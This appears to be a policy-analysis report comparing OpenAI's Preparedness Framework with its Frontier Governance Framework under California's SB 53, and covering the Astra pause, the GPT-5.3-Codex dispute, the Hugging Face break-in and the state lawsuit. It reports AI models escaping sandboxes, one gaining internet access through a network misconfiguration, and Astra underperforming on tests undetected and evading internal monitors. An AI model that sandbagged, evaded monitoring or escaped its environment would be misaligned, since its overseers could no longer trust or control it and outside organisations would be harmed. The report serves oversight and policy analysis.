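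On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

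On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The company also paused many other Astra workloads, but some training and evaluation already met the new requirements and went ahead.

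In a post on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release in the same post and released Astra two days later.

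Because Astra was designated Critical, the PF required OpenAI to stop developing it until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and then to apply them during training and internal use as well as at release. In practice, OpenAI stopped part of the work while it tightened its controls, including stronger isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of all tool use, and an alignment test that Astra models had to pass before internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company read the PF as requiring safeguards "even for internal deployment".

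It is less clear whether OpenAI ever specified a Critical standard in the PF's sense. Its August and September posts describe many controls but no standard comparable to the PF's list of security controls for High. The September post describes Critical as requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release, and does not mention a halt.

Astra's cyber skills would put it in Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), and OpenAI would have had to evaluate it before release, find the residual risk acceptable and record why. The FGF would have constrained OpenAI little in August, because its processes apply mainly to models that outsiders can use and it restricts further development only by implication. OpenAI could have continued every Astra training run that month without clearly breaking the FGF. Only the Preparedness Framework contains an explicit instruction to stop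 development, and OpenAI does not present that document as its framework under California law.

### Competitors, final decisions and revisions

The Preparedness Framework contains an exception that the Frontier Governance Framework lacks. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

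The FGF looks stricter than the Preparedness Framework on responding to competitors, since it doesn't expressly permit OpenAI to lower its safeguards because of one. But the practical difference is small, because the FGF commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" safeguards and lists market analysis and lessons from other deployed models among the sources for risk assessments.

The PF also specifies who accepts the remaining risk, which the FGF covers only by cross-reference. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can act without it. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

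OpenAI can revise either document, but it has to give reasons only for changes to the FGF, such as deleting the rule on residual risk. A change to the PF needs a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership. The 2025 version of the PF included a change log, but the PF does not commit OpenAI to publishing its reasons, so OpenAI could delete the halt clause without explanation.

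### Where the FGF goes further

The FGF is more demanding than the PF on several points, including published reasons. Its yearly assessments also run from fixed dates, unlike the PF's yearly reviews.

The FGF also brings back manipulation as a risk category, so one of OpenAI's safety frameworks again covers influence operations and election interference. The change is modest because the category has no tiers.

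It is less clear which framework is stronger on loss of control. The FGF has exploratory tiers for a model's ability to deceive and evade monitoring, which the PF treats only as research categories. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without detection when pushed to do so, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These findings are some of the evidence OpenAI would need to decide whether a model has reached the FGF's Tier 2, which requires it to evade detection "reliably". But the FGF names no response to Tier 2, while the PF requires that if a High or Critical model can undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must hold up against that ability.

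OpenAI said in May that the Preparedness Framework (PF) remains its foundation and goes beyond the law. The PF's halt clause, self-improvement thresholds and safeguards tied to High capability support that claim. The claim does not hold for manipulation, which the EU's Code requires companies to address and the PF leaves out.

### Revisions since May 2026

On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the document to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and gave no date.

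OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November. It still linked to the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. On 29 October it revised a separate document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A week later it rated a second model Critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

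OpenAI's practices have changed more than the PF has. In its 18 November post, OpenAI described safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and frontier training without live internet access. Citing the same post, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A model in training had gained limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting a network misconfiguration.

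On 30 November, OpenAI called on leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). This industry proposal did not amend the Preparedness Framework.

No revision of the FGF has surfaced either. OpenAI's August and September posts about Astra repeatedly assess the model against the PF but never mention the FGF.

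## Whether it weakened OpenAI's safety commitments

OpenAI deleted nothing from the Preparedness Framework (PF) when it published the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF). The PF still contains the halt clause and the safeguards tied to High capability. The charge against OpenAI concerns the legal force of these commitments. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI gave that title to the FGF, the less detailed of the two documents. The more specific promises in the PF therefore fall outside the duty to comply.

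OpenAI moved those promises out of the law's reach only if the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework from January to May 2026, which is plausible but unproven. If it was not, OpenAI did not remove any legal obligation in May, but it passed up a chance to make the Preparedness Framework's promises enforceable.

No named critic appears to have said that the FGF itself weakened OpenAI's safety commitments, although a general search could easily miss a post by someone who follows OpenAI's policies closely. The closest criticism comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute's latest index lists OpenAI among four companies that weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. KQED does not say which change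 at OpenAI the institute meant.

### The argument against Anthropic

The Midas Project made this argument about Anthropic, which published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

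Gallagher predicted that other companies would do the same, but she did not discuss the FGF. Her article is undated and mentions nothing later than 20 March 2026, so she probably wrote it before the FGF came out. Her argument extends easily to OpenAI, because the FGF also has tiers with no safeguards attached and OpenAI also kept its detailed policy separate.

Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the statutory framework matters because SB 53 requires a published justification only for changes to the statutory framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That commitment was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law did not require Anthropic to justify the change, though Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, did explain it. OpenAI has not made a similar cut to its Preparedness Framework.

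### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best evidence for the charge is the Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on the detail in the Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence of High capability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability and applied the classification as a precaution.

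For a model at that level, the PF requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

In a note in the same section, OpenAI said it went ahead because it had "recently realized" that the PF's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

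The Midas Project complained under SB 53 that these safeguards were missing. Nolan reported that the group also doubted OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler came to the same view.

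The critics have the better reading. In the PF's cybersecurity entry, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get around the company's monitoring and sandboxes. The column of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can fairly argue that a safeguard is pointless where the risk is absent, but the PF already provided a way to make that argument. An appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a claim that can support a case against misalignment risk, and long-range autonomy evaluations as the evidence for it. OpenAI had no robust evaluations of that kind and relied on proxies.

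The evidence OpenAI had was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by the security lab Irregular, but OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The company promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the PF, but none appears to have followed. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

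### Would the same complaint work under the FGF?

The Midas Project would have had a much weaker case under the FGF. GPT-5.3-Codex would probably belong in Tier 2, which requires no safeguards, so the group could not have shown that a promised safeguard was missing.

It could still have checked whether OpenAI followed the procedure, which was to run its evaluations before release and then either record why it considered the remaining risk acceptable or hold the model back. OpenAI would probably have passed, because its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards against cyber misuse and found them sufficient.

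The FGF's commitment on internal use would not have helped the group either. It applies only "in some cases" that OpenAI does not specify, so nobody outside the company could prove that it covered GPT-5.3-Codex.

Precise promises make breaches easy to see. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, which pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular benchmark. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%. Anyone could compare the score with the limit, so xAI had to give some explanation, and it said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

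### What OpenAI could say in reply

OpenAI answers most directly in the FGF, where it writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". This is true as guidance for readers, but it is a weak legal argument. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to comply with "a frontier AI framework", and OpenAI applies that name only to the FGF. The FGF's cross-reference to the PF does not strengthen the argument, because it covers only the appendix on who makes decisions, not the halt clause or the required safeguards.

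Relying on this argument could also cause problems for OpenAI. The FGF gives little detail on some of the ten matters in the statute, such as risk from internal use and the test for a substantially modified model. The PF covers both more fully, so OpenAI might want to cite it if the state called the FGF inadequate. OpenAI would then struggle to argue that the PF's other promises are voluntary.

A stronger defence is that SB 53 protects the PF indirectly. The law bans misleading statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", whichever document they appear in. An analysis published by the California Legislature lists such statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework as separate grounds for a penalty. If OpenAI falsely announced that it had applied the PF's safeguards to a Critical model, the state could seek a penalty.

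But OpenAI could break its promise without deceiving anyone, by setting the halt clause aside and saying so openly. If it kept the PF on its website while quietly ignoring it, the document might become misleading, but the state would have to overcome the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Lawmakers added that exemption by amendment, according to the California State Assembly analysis. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI disclosed its weak monitoring and its reading of the PF. Those disclosures would help it answer an accusation of deception, but not a complaint that the safeguards were missing.

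OpenAI could also point out that it was always free to revise the PF, which it calls "a living document". SB 53 lets developers revise their statutory frameworks too, but they must follow the current text until they do. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that this was a low bar, since developers can adopt a plan of their choice and change it as needed, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it. Because OpenAI's statutory framework is the FGF, it has no such duty to follow the PF. That difference would have mattered in February, because OpenAI released the model and reinterpreted the text instead of amending it first.

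The best argument for keeping hard triggers out of a legal document comes from Anthropic. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, said the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Legal penalties would add to that pressure. OpenAI labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High without definitive proof and was accused of breaking the law within a week. A company that expects such an accusation has a reason to be less cautious next time. Gallagher proposes that outsiders write the standards and check compliance, as they do for company accounts, but SB 53 requires neither.

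OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which it acted on when it paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, less than two months after the company published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off.

Several experts thought the models had reached the PF's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin said that one of them "looks awfully like" it met the criteria (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy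 Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it was carrying out a review.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute over long-range autonomy. The July models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and OpenAI already rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity. So even under OpenAI's reading of the PF, large-scale internal use of that model seems to have required the safeguards.

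The FGF required neither those safeguards nor a halt in development. If the experts were right that the models had reached the Critical level, OpenAI's policy required it to stop developing them, but SB 53 gave California no clear way to enforce this.

SB 53 also did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident. The law excludes evaluations only from its provision on deception, and only when they are "designed to elicit this behavior" (Mayer Brown 2025). KQED therefore slightly overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which was designed to measure hacking skill. The state could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have to prove deception and increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers did have internal incidents in mind, since a developer's notice must state whether internal use was involved.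 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. According to The Next Web, it wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, a definition that fits the Hugging Face break-in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

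OpenAI would hardly have asked for this if it wanted only to minimise its legal duties, but it may have had other motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to pay for compliance, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes through in time.

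OpenAI could have bound itself without waiting for the legislature by writing the monitoring duty into the FGF, since SB 53 would then have required it to comply. It may have wanted a rule that also bound its competitors. Its request did not change the PF's promises, because it did not address what a developer must do when a model crosses a capability threshold.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. He had announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and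 Other Equitable Relief* cites both.

The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, the PF or the FGF. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a claim under it can rest on the breach of another statute.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled the public. He does not identify the policies in that passage, but they could include the PF or security rules that OpenAI has never published. If a court accepts the claim, OpenAI will face legal consequences for its safety assurances without the state having to show that those assurances were part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

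Bonta had more than one reason to prefer the older laws. SB 53's reporting rules may not have covered the incident, and the FGF gave him few precise promises to enforce. The older laws also allow remedies beyond SB 53's civil penalty. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas largely with information that was already public. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

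OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would continue to work with the Attorney General's office. In the remarks reported, he did not say whether OpenAI had followed its own policies.
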